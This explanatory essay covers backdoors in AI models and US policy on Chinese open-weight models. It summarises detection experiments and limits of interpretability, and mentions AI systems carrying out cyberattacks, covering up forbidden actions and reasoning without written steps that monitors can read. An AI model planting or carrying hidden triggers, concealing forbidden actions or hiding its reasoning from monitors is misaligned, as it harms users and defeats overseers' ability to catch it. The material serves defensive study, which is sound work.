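Their other proof covers an inspector who has both the weights and the training data. The dishonest company uses the agreed data and follows the agreed procedure, but tampers with the random numbers it needs. To tell the resulting model from an honest one, the inspector would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible, such as finding short vectors in a high-dimensional lattice.

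This stronger result is much narrower, applying to two simple types of network, each with a single hidden layer between input and output. A large language model has dozens of layers, and its training repeatedly adjusts the random numbers it started with. Goldwasser and colleagues called their result a proof of concept and left open whether such a backdoor could survive that kind of training.

The proofs show what a dishonest trainer could do, whether in Hangzhou or California. They are not evidence that any released model contains a backdoor. They also don't show that every backdoor is undetectable, since a less careful attacker may leave obvious traces. The paper's summary, that "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", is true only in the sense that no method can catch them all. The paper gives sounder practical advice, which is that anyone who uses a classifier from a trainer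 they don't trust should assume some risk remains.

A newer proof, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), is of some use to defenders after an attack. It covers attackers who can plant a backdoor only through the answers attached to training examples. The model has to learn from those examples which inputs trigger the backdoor, so a defender with equally many examples can learn the same rule by repeating the training. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from a defender with enough examples.

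However, the defender needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor. The victim of an attack might be able to collect these and use them to block further triggers, but a power company deciding whether to install a new model would have no such examples. A dishonest developer also controls all of training, so Kaneko's restriction on the attacker might not apply.

### Searching for a trigger

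Testing a model with random inputs is close to hopeless. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its backdoor responds to one particular sequence of three. There are 100,000 × 100,000 × 100,000 = 10^15 possible sequences. A tester who tried a billion different ones would cover

10^9 / 10^15 = 1/1,000,000

of them, or one in a million. At a thousand tests a second, that would take less than 12 days, but trying every sequence would take almost 32,000 years.

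The tester could cover more sequences by packing many into each prompt. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 998 three-token sequences, so a billion such prompts would cover about one possible sequence in a thousand. This assumes that the trigger still works in the middle of random text and that the tester notices when it does.

Real detection methods use clues from the model to search for a trigger. A combination lock with four dials has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a burglar needs at most 40 tries. Someone who has a model's weights can similarly calculate which changes to an input make a suspicious output more likely, and move towards the trigger step by step. If the model signalled each correct token as clearly as the lock signals each digit, finding three of them would take at most 300,000 tries. Real models give much fainter clues, but using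 them is still far better than guessing blindly.

Models sometimes repeat parts of their training data, which can include examples containing the backdoor's secret trigger phrase. A tester can also look for the backdoor's behaviour without searching for the trigger, because the weights have to contain that behaviour whether or not anyone has typed the phrase.

### Reviewing a change to a model

Looking for a backdoor's effect works best when the tester has an earlier version of the model that they trust. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) studied a company that pays a supplier to fine-tune its small coding model. In some cases the supplier adds a backdoor, so that when a prompt contains a secret phrase, the model writes code that sends web requests to the wrong address.

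Bulut fine-tuned a 270-million-parameter model more than 1,500 times, with and without backdoors. A script compared the weights before and after each update and produced one page listing the tokens most affected. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then read the page and a short description of what the supplier was supposed to do. In one case, every web address in the sample tasks ended in "test", and the page showed that the update made the model more likely to write "invalid" there instead. A reader could infer, without knowing the secret phrase, that the update redirected web requests.

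GPT-6 Astra flagged 40 of the 47 updates with this backdoor and correctly described what all 40 did. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean updates (2.2%). When Bulut removed the rows that showed the backdoor, it flagged none of the 47, which is good evidence that it had been relying on those rows.

An even simpler check did slightly better. Bulut ran the old and new models on six ordinary tasks, none containing the secret phrase, and listed the tokens that the update had made more likely. With this list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47. The backdoor had evidently caused small, measurable changes in the model's behaviour on ordinary tasks, even though its visible answers looked normal.

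The results were much worse for changes that the page wasn't designed to reveal. GPT-6 Astra found none of the 12 backdoors that altered a single character of a web address, and only 2 of 16 harmful updates of kinds that another AI model had proposed. It also found none of 48 backdoors in updates made with LoRA, a popular training technique that adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The comparison of outputs revealed 41 of those 48. Bulut didn't test either detection method against an attacker who knew about it.

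A false alarm rate of 2.2% would also make most flags wrong if few updates had the backdoor. Suppose a website checked 100,000 updates, of which 100 had it. At these rates, the website would flag about 85 of the bad updates and almost 2,200 of the clean ones, so only about one flag in 27 would be correct. Each flag comes with a specific finding that an engineer could check, but someone would have to check all of the roughly 2,300 findings.

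For Chinese models, the biggest limitation is that this method needs a trusted earlier version. A German company could use it to see what a contractor had done to Qwen, but not to check Qwen itself, because the company has no version of Qwen that it knows to be clean.

### Judging a model on its own

Backdoors are harder to detect without a trusted version of the model for comparison. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave an AI model pairs of fine-tuned models and asked which one in each pair had the backdoor. It chose correctly all 17 times, but when it assessed each model separately, it flagged only 2 of 17.

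Bulut also reports an experiment by Yuchen Zeng and colleagues with larger models, of 8 to 31 billion parameters. They planted backdoors by editing a few of the models' artificial neurons, then asked two leading AI models to audit the results. The auditors could examine the weights and run the models. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner that combines several methods, including a search for triggers, and can work without a trusted version:

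| Auditor | Models with a backdoor | Models without a planted backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Flagged 73% of 114 | Flagged 1 of 103 and gave no verdict on the other 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Flagged 56% of 114 | Flagged 2 of 103 |
| Tanveer's scanner | Labelled 4 of 5 "backdoored" and 1 "suspicious" | Labelled all 17 "suspicious" |

These detection rates are impressive for models that nobody can read line by line. But GPT-6 Astra and the scanner cleared none of the clean models. A buyer could reasonably reject a model labeled "backdoored", but would learn almost nothing from the label "suspicious". Tanveer's figures also come from models used to develop the scanner, so the scanner might do worse on new models.

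The researchers in all these experiments planted the backdoors themselves, which let them count successes and failures. A government with years to prepare might do something quite different, so the figures are poor estimates of the chance of catching a state-backed backdoor in a model like Kimi K3.

By April 2025, the security firm Protect AI had reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious findings across 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Fedasiuk cites the figure as evidence that poisoned models are already a well-established problem. Childress and colleagues are more cautious about the scanner's warnings of backdoors in model architectures, noting that no public analysis had shown that anyone could trigger one. The findings are grounds for inspecting many files more closely, but they are not 352,000 confirmed attacks.

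### The limits of interpretability

The ideal solution would be to understand a model well enough to say what every part does. Two leading research teams have set that goal aside for now. Google DeepMind's team moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems during 2025, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's team announced its own change of direction on 3 December 2026.

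Lindsey, who wrote Anthropic's announcement, said that safety work needs interpretability now, to catch bad behaviour as it happens and to find out what caused it. Claude and other AI systems had already carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions.

The team is also concerned that a model's written reasoning will reveal less to inspectors than it used to. Researchers often monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers, but newer models can solve more problems without writing the steps. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at this than its earlier models. Lindsey said this made it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly.

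The change of direction shows only that these teams expect other work to be more useful soon; full understanding may still be possible. But Anthropic has the weights, the training data and the people who built Claude, and even its team has put other work ahead of fully understanding it. An outside inspector who has only the weights of a Chinese model is in a much worse position to understand that model.

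The shift towards monitoring could help users of downloaded models, though. Someone who runs a model on their own machines can watch its internal activity, which a customer of a hosted service normally can't. A monitor might detect a backdoor that an earlier inspection missed, once the backdoor became active. But it could prevent the first attempt only if it could also stop the model from acting.

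### Whether hidden traits can spread

Thompson's backdoor was hard to remove because it copied itself into each new compiler. Older AI models can also shape newer ones, since developers often train new models on text that older ones generated. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that a model can pass on a trait through text that seems unrelated to that trait, an effect they called subliminal learning.

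*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments in which researchers tell a "teacher" model to act obsessed with cats, for example, and ask it to continue number sequences such as "845, 778, 982". They then train a "student" model on the numbers, which contain no reference to cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes gives answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" Cloud and colleagues reliably got such results with OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and a small Qwen model.

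No reviewer could have predicted this by reading the training data, which was just lists of numbers. It is a clear case of harmless-looking source producing a model with an unexpected trait.

But Cloud and colleagues observed the effect only when the teacher and student started from the same base model. They also proved mathematically why this matters. Roughly, if two models begin with the same weights, training one to imitate the other's output pulls its weights in a similar direction, even when the output is unrelated to the trait. If the starting weights differ, there is no reason to expect the same numbers to produce the same trait.

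So a model built on Qwen might pick up a hidden trait from text that another version of Qwen wrote. These experiments give no reason to expect a Llama model to pick it up from the same text. A Llama model could still learn anything the text openly showed. If Qwen wrote insecure code, for instance, any model trained on that code might learn to write insecure code too.

Researchers also dispute how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to one method of fine-tuning. If that is right, the effect may matter less when developers train all of a model's weights. The paper focuses on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. That lack of disclosure also makes the original results with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 harder to explain.

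Subliminal learning is much less reliable than Thompson's attack, because the student model only sometimes inherited the trait, while his compiler passed on its backdoor every time. The teacher model's preference for cats also appeared without a trigger. A backdoor stays inactive until someone supplies one, so the cat experiment doesn't show that a backdoor would spread in the same way.

A backdoor can reach another model more simply through fine-tuning, because the new model starts with a copy of the old one's weights.

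Subliminal learning matters more for rebuilding a model from scratch. Even fully open models may train on text that a closed model wrote, and Zingg and colleagues note that users must then also place some trust in the closed model's developer. An outsider who repeated the training with the same text could reproduce any trait the text carried. If such traits pass only between models that share a base, the outsider could reduce that risk by having an unrelated model rewrite the text, much as Wheeler used an unrelated compiler.

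## The 2025–2026 attempts to restrict Chinese AI models

Nobody can yet show that a large AI model is free of backdoors. American politicians who want to restrict Chinese models cite this uncertainty as one reason, and many also cite Huawei. So far the US government has banned DeepSeek from its own computers but still lets American businesses use Chinese models.

### The senators' letter

On 1 August 2025, seven Republican senators wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick about DeepSeek and other Chinese open models. They recalled that Congress had paid to remove Huawei's equipment after a determination that it "could contain backdoors for PRC espionage", and they wanted to avoid a repeat (Office of Senator Young, 2025).

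Congress acted against Huawei on the possibility of a backdoor and never published a finding that the company had planted one. That precedent sets a very low bar for restricting the next technology, since almost any program or model could contain a backdoor.

The senators asked Lutnick to look for backdoors in Chinese models and to report any "verifiable or likely cases" of those models passing Americans' data to China's military or surveillance companies. They did not ask for a ban. Their second request sought evidence of misconduct, which had been scarce in the Huawei debate.

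Most of the evidence in the letter concerned DeepSeek's online service or the company itself. For example, the security firm Wiz had found an unprotected DeepSeek database containing more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. The lapse was serious, but it couldn't have exposed the chats of someone running DeepSeek's weights on their own machine. The senators also cited press reports, based on an unnamed official's account, that American officials believed DeepSeek had willingly helped China's military and intelligence services.

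A year later, Rest of World found that nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. By then the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, had published several reports on Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, by Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, summarises CAISI's findings. The models were unusually easy to mislead with instructions hidden in the text they read, and they often repeated the Chinese government's views. One DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. These weaknesses are real, but a tester can measure them without knowing a secret trigger.

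### DeepSeek on government computers

Congress had put its bans on Kaspersky and Huawei in annual defence acts, and it did the same with DeepSeek. Sharma recounts that the act for 2026, passed in December 2025, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days.

DHS extended the ban to civilian agencies with an order dated 24 July 2026, which it didn't publish until October. It used a 2018 supply-chain security law that, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), grew out of DHS's 2017 directive against Kaspersky. The law created a council of federal agencies that investigates suppliers and recommends which to exclude. The DHS Secretary can then issue an order for civilian agencies.

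Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that agencies had to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove any they already had, either immediately or after asking for an exception within 60 days. The 2017 directive gave agencies 90 days before they had to start removing Kaspersky products.

DHS's reasons mostly concerned DeepSeek's own service. DHS noted that the company's servers were in China, where the authorities had broad powers to access them, and that the service collected personal information. It also feared that officials might type sensitive material into DeepSeek's apps, and cited research that found critical flaws in the iPhone app. Its only stated concern about the models was that they "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities".

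Unlike the Czech agency NÚKIB, DHS did not exempt DeepSeek models that run locally with no connection to the company's servers, although most of its reasons for the restriction would have supported an exemption. It may have wanted a rule that was easy to follow, since an exemption would have required it to trust every agency to isolate its copies properly. An agency with a strong reason to keep a local model could ask for an exception.

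The order doesn't bind private businesses or individuals (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026). It also names only DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has proposed the No Adversarial AI Act, which would ban all foreign adversaries' AI models from federal systems. Congress hadn't passed it when he welcomed the DHS order in October (House Select Committee on China, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems*, 2026).

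### The Entity List and Kimi K3

Some officials wanted to do more than remove DeepSeek from government computers. In 2025 a panel of government agencies approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the export blacklist that already included Huawei and Kaspersky. But the Trump administration held back for fear of escalating tensions with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

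In July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models at a much lower price. Officials accused Moonshot of building it partly through distillation, training a model on another model's answers. Moonshot denied the accusation. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table".

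The administration also revived several older ideas. According to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, officials had drafted an executive order that would make American companies liable for security breaches involving Chinese models they hosted, and had considered an official warning against using the models. Administration sources told Axios that a ban might be unnecessary if procurement rules, the threat of blacklisting and public pressure persuaded companies to drop the models. They planned to highlight "potential backdoors" as part of that campaign.

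According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), the US government still hadn't put any Chinese developer on the Entity List over distillation by mid-October. A listing probably wouldn't have changed much for American users, because the list restricts what Americans may sell to a company, not what they may download from it. Zhipu, another Chinese developer, was already on the list when Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM 5.2 model to investigate a cyberattack that July. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase was also using GLM 5.2.

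A listing could make future Chinese models worse by cutting their developers off from American chips, but it would not affect a hidden behaviour in a model people had already downloaded.

The distillation dispute has also confused the debate about security. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. If the accusation is right, those companies were dishonest with their American competitors. That may be a reason to distrust them, as ZTE's guilty plea over illegal exports to Iran was, but it doesn't show whether their weights contain a backdoor. Bloomberg Government's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that a bill from Representative Bill Huizenga deals with distillation directly by asking the government to identify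 offenders and consider sanctions.

Another worry is that hackers will use powerful Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee cite breaches at South Korean banks in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Barring an American company from using a Chinese model to answer customers would not have prevented those breaches.

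### Rules for derivative models

A derivative model is one made from another model, for example by training it further or compressing it. Anyone writing a restriction has to decide which of these it covers.

Congress banned anything Kaspersky had developed "in whole or in part", and the Commerce Department later banned products containing Kaspersky's code under any brand name. An engineer could identify that code even in a rebranded product.

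A Senate bill, S. 765, would bar executive agencies from using the DeepSeek application and any successor from High Flyer, the Chinese investment firm behind DeepSeek, or from a company High Flyer owns, according to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*. This wording wouldn't clearly stop an unrelated company from renaming DeepSeek's weights and selling the result to a federal agency.

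The DHS order goes much further, covering third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That clearly includes a chatbot running on a retrained DeepSeek model. Read literally, it might also include an American model trained on DeepSeek's answers, or even a payroll program that somebody wrote with DeepSeek's help. DHS probably didn't mean to ban the payroll program, but an agency would have to guess which products the rule covered.

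The Kaspersky wording would work for some derivative models but not for others:

| How someone makes the derivative | Does it contain the original weights? | Could a hidden behaviour carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model further | Yes, with changes | Yes, unless the new training happens to remove it |
| Compressing it | Yes, in a less precise form | Yes, though compression might damage it |
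| Merging it with another model | Partly | Possibly |
| Training a different model on its answers | No | Mainly if the answers openly show the behaviour |

A ban on models developed "in part" from Chinese ones would fairly naturally cover the first three, but it isn't clear whether it would cover the last, where the developer copies no weights. Including such models would make the rule very broad, because people often publish AI-written text and developers collect it for training. Excluding them would make sense if the worry is backdoors, since hidden traits seem to spread through such text mainly between models with a common base. It would make less sense if the aim is to reduce China's influence on what models say about politics.

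Enforcement is also difficult. Inspecting a product may not reveal which model it came from, especially after several rounds of retraining and merging, so regulators would often have to rely on what the maker told them. The Treasury Department and the White House science office have discussed making companies disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Remler doubts that labels would mean much to customers unless the government also published thorough tests of the models. But with labels, an agency could at least identify which of its products contain DeepSeek, which it has to do before it can follow the DHS order.

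### A coding tool built on Kimi

Senator Tom Cotton raised a case of this kind with Lutnick on 29 July 2026. Cursor, an American coding tool, has an agent built on Kimi, and defence contractors use Cursor to write software for the Pentagon. Cotton calls this "especially concerning" in *Cotton to Lutnick* (Office of Senator Tom Cotton, 2026). The House committees, which had opened their own investigation in April, also examined Cursor's maker, Anysphere, along with Airbnb and the food delivery company DoorDash. In the portions of their report covered in Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees didn't accuse any of these companies of breaking the law.

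To see what the rules would do, suppose an American company downloads Kimi's weights, trains them further on programming tasks and runs the resulting model on American servers. A defence contractor's engineers then use the model to write a program that tracks military supplies.

Moonshot can't see the engineers' requests or update the tool. The American company controls both, so the main worries from the Kaspersky case apply to that company instead. But if Moonshot had trained a hidden behaviour into Kimi before releasing it, that behaviour could remain in the tool. For example, the tool might leave out a check on the length of incoming messages whenever a request mentioned a particular military system.

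Cotton also wrote that Chinese models produce more vulnerable code when the user is American, but he cited no source. Remler describes a related finding by the security firm CrowdStrike: DeepSeek's R1 model was up to 1.5 times as likely to write severely flawed code when a request mentioned topics the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. This is a good reason to check R1's code carefully, but the finding concerned the topic of the request, not the user's nationality, and it didn't involve Kimi. It also doesn't show that anybody intended the effect, which might be an accidental result of training the model to avoid those topics.

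Few of the existing and proposed rules would clearly reach the contractor's tool:

| Rule | Would it stop the contractor from using the tool? |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon's DeepSeek ban | No. Cotton asked for similar bans on other Chinese models |
| The DHS order | No, because it covers DeepSeek and only civilian agencies |
| S. 765 | No, because neither High Flyer nor a company it owns supplies the tool |
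| Adding Moonshot to the Entity List | No, because the list restricts exports to Moonshot |
| The No Adversarial AI Act | Perhaps not, because the tool runs on private systems and the government receives only the finished program |
| A supply-chain order against Moonshot | Probably, if it covered derivatives and the Pentagon's contractors |
| Cotton's proposed ban on contractors' use of Chinese models | Yes, if it covered derivatives |

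Under a supply-chain order, contractors may not provide or use a banned supplier's products in carrying out a federal contract, according to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, a guide by the law firm PilieroMazza. But after an earlier order against the Swiss security company Acronis, an article in The National Law Review complained that contractors could only speculate about what counted as "use". An engineer who asks a banned coding tool for 20 lines of code has surely used it. It is less clear whether the contractor has broken the rule if a small supplier wrote one component with the tool two years earlier.

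Banning the tool also wouldn't remove the code it had already written. The supply program would stay on the Pentagon's computers, perhaps with no record of which parts came from the model. But that code is ordinary source code, which people can read and test far more easily than a model's weights. The contractor should review it whether a person or a model wrote it. A review would reduce the risk but not eliminate it, because a deliberate flaw can look like a mistake.

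### Whether the Commerce Department could ban a download

All these rules work through government purchasing or exports. The Commerce Department could try to reach ordinary American businesses through its ICTS power, which it used to ban Kaspersky in 2024. Remler suggests using it to stop American companies from hosting certain Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. He thinks a rush to ban the models would fail, because a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded.

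The Department would first have to show that a free download is a transaction. Under the regulations, transactions include acquiring, transferring, installing or using technology, none of which requires payment. The regulations also cover technology designed by a company under Chinese jurisdiction, even if an American website supplies it. Downloading Kimi K3 from Hugging Face therefore seems to be a transaction.

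The Department would also need to show that a foreign country or citizen has an interest in property involved in the transaction. Moonshot's licence is good evidence that Moonshot still has an interest in K3's weights. It requires any company that sells access to hosted models and has annual revenue above $20 million to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.

The Department's case would be weakest against developers that let everyone use their weights with almost no conditions, although their models might be just as dangerous. These developers would still own any copyright in the weights, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects numbers that a training program produced automatically.

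The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind the 2019 executive order, contains an exemption that is probably a bigger obstacle. It bars the president from restricting imports of "information or informational materials". The exemption applies "regardless of format or medium of transmission", whether or not anyone pays for the material. Congress gave examples such as books, films and news feeds, but did not limit the exemption to them.

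Developers could argue that weights are information because they are a published file of numbers that anyone may copy and researchers can study. Two federal courts read the exemption broadly in 2020, when they blocked Commerce Department restrictions on the video app TikTok. The government said it was regulating business dealings, but the judges found that the restrictions would also indirectly limit the videos and other material that users shared. The Biden administration withdrew the underlying order in 2021, before an appeals court settled the question.

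The government could answer that people watched TikTok's videos for their content, whereas hardly anyone reads a model's weights; people run them like a program. Kaspersky's antivirus software was also a file of numbers, yet the Department was able to stop Kaspersky from distributing it. The Department did let Kaspersky keep selling purely informational reports. Weights fall somewhere between those reports and the antivirus program, because the same model can answer questions about history and operate a computer.

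The exemption therefore seems a serious obstacle to banning downloads, but a weaker defence for a company that sells access to a hosted model, because it provides a continuing service. The defence would probably be weakest for an API hosted in China, because its users also send their data abroad.

A download ban could also raise free speech problems, as a Brookings researcher named Chan told CNBC (quoted in Slashdot's *Lawmakers Probe Growing Use of Chinese AI Models In US Companies*, 2026). In 2000 a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The argument is harder to make for weights, which people can't read as they read code, though researchers do exchange and study them.

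Even if the Department overcame these objections, its findings against Kaspersky would apply poorly to a downloaded model, because they concerned data collection and updates. The Department would have to base its case on what the developer might have hidden in the weights before releasing them.

Congress could avoid the emergency-powers exemption by passing its own law, as it did for TikTok in 2024. The Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025, relying on the government's concern that China could collect Americans' data through the app. That justification would apply to DeepSeek's own app, but not to a model that runs locally and sends no data to China.

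### Restriction, testing or procurement limits

Cotton began his argument for restrictions with the difficulty of inspection, writing that "Backdoors may be embedded into open weight Chinese models, and auditing produces limited assurances." British inspectors had used almost the same words about Huawei after years of reading its source code. Auditors know even less about what a model's weights might contain, so his conclusion about auditing is sound. But it also applies to American models, and his case for treating Chinese models differently depends on the power of the Chinese government.

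His remedies are narrower than his warning might suggest. He wants to extend the government's DeepSeek bans to more Chinese models and stop all federal contractors from using them. He also calls for support for American open models and tighter controls on chip exports. He doesn't propose banning ordinary companies from using Chinese models.

In the Just Security article *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy proposes testing all sufficiently capable models, whatever country they come from. A model could enter the American market if it passed tests for dangers such as aiding cyberattacks, helping to make biological weapons and escaping human control. MacCarthy points out that China already requires developers to submit their models for review before public release, although it mainly checks for forbidden content.

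This approach is fairer to an honest Chinese developer, and it would catch dangerous American models that a rule based on origin would miss. But it addresses different dangers from the ones Cotton raised. A model could pass every test on MacCarthy's list and still write bad code when its prompt contained a secret phrase.

Remler also wants to test models first, but he would then use the results to justify restrictions on Chinese ones. He argues that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies, which is a fair criticism of how the United States handled Huawei. He estimates that CAISI could run regular tests for $60 million a year. He says American hosting companies have done little testing of their own. Microsoft is the only major one to have said publicly that it specifically tested a Chinese model, and its documentation now makes customers responsible for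 evaluating models it doesn't sell directly.

Remler is too optimistic about backdoors, though. He lists them among the things that testers can measure, but existing methods can find only some planted backdoors and can't show that a model has none. If a test required proof that a model had no backdoor, no model from any country could pass.

Sharma would limit domestic restrictions mainly to what the government buys, and would inspect both open and closed models. Sharma doubts that banning downloads would be lawful, and notes that every restriction Congress has enacted on Chinese models works through government purchasing. Courts have accepted that approach for Kaspersky and Huawei. Its weakness is that government and private software overlap. Remler points out that code a start-up writes today might be part of a defence contractor's product next year.

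Opponents of a ban also argue that it would deprive American companies of useful tools. Uren writes that Chinese open models are cheap, can run on a company's own hardware, and have proved capable in cybersecurity. Hugging Face turned to a Chinese model only after American ones refused to analyse the attack on its systems, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from a hacker.

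Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading American AI companies of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors. The accusation doesn't fit OpenAI well, because OpenAI later joined an industry letter against restricting open models. Anthropic didn't sign the letter. It said it opposed a blanket ban but wanted measures against distillation by Chinese companies, which are its competitors. Nvidia, which sells chips to people who run open models, supported the letter.

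### Dependence and the House investigation

Sharma thinks Huawei's power came from dependence, not backdoors, and wants the United States to offer other countries good open models of its own.

The House committees reached a similar conclusion on 20 November 2026, though they also warned about security. In the headline of their press release (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026), they accused China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to its models. They titled their first group of recommendations "Build the American Alternative".

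The lawmakers' evidence on dependence is mixed. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash estimated that replacing one Chinese model built into a larger system could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Six months is slow, but the estimate is for one deeply embedded model, and DoorDash had deployed models from 25 Chinese families. By comparison, small American carriers have taken years to replace Huawei's equipment.

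Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or had a commercial agreement with one. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduced the risk of sending users' data directly to China.

Congress may go further in the defence act for 2027. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another. Congress was still working on the bill in early December.
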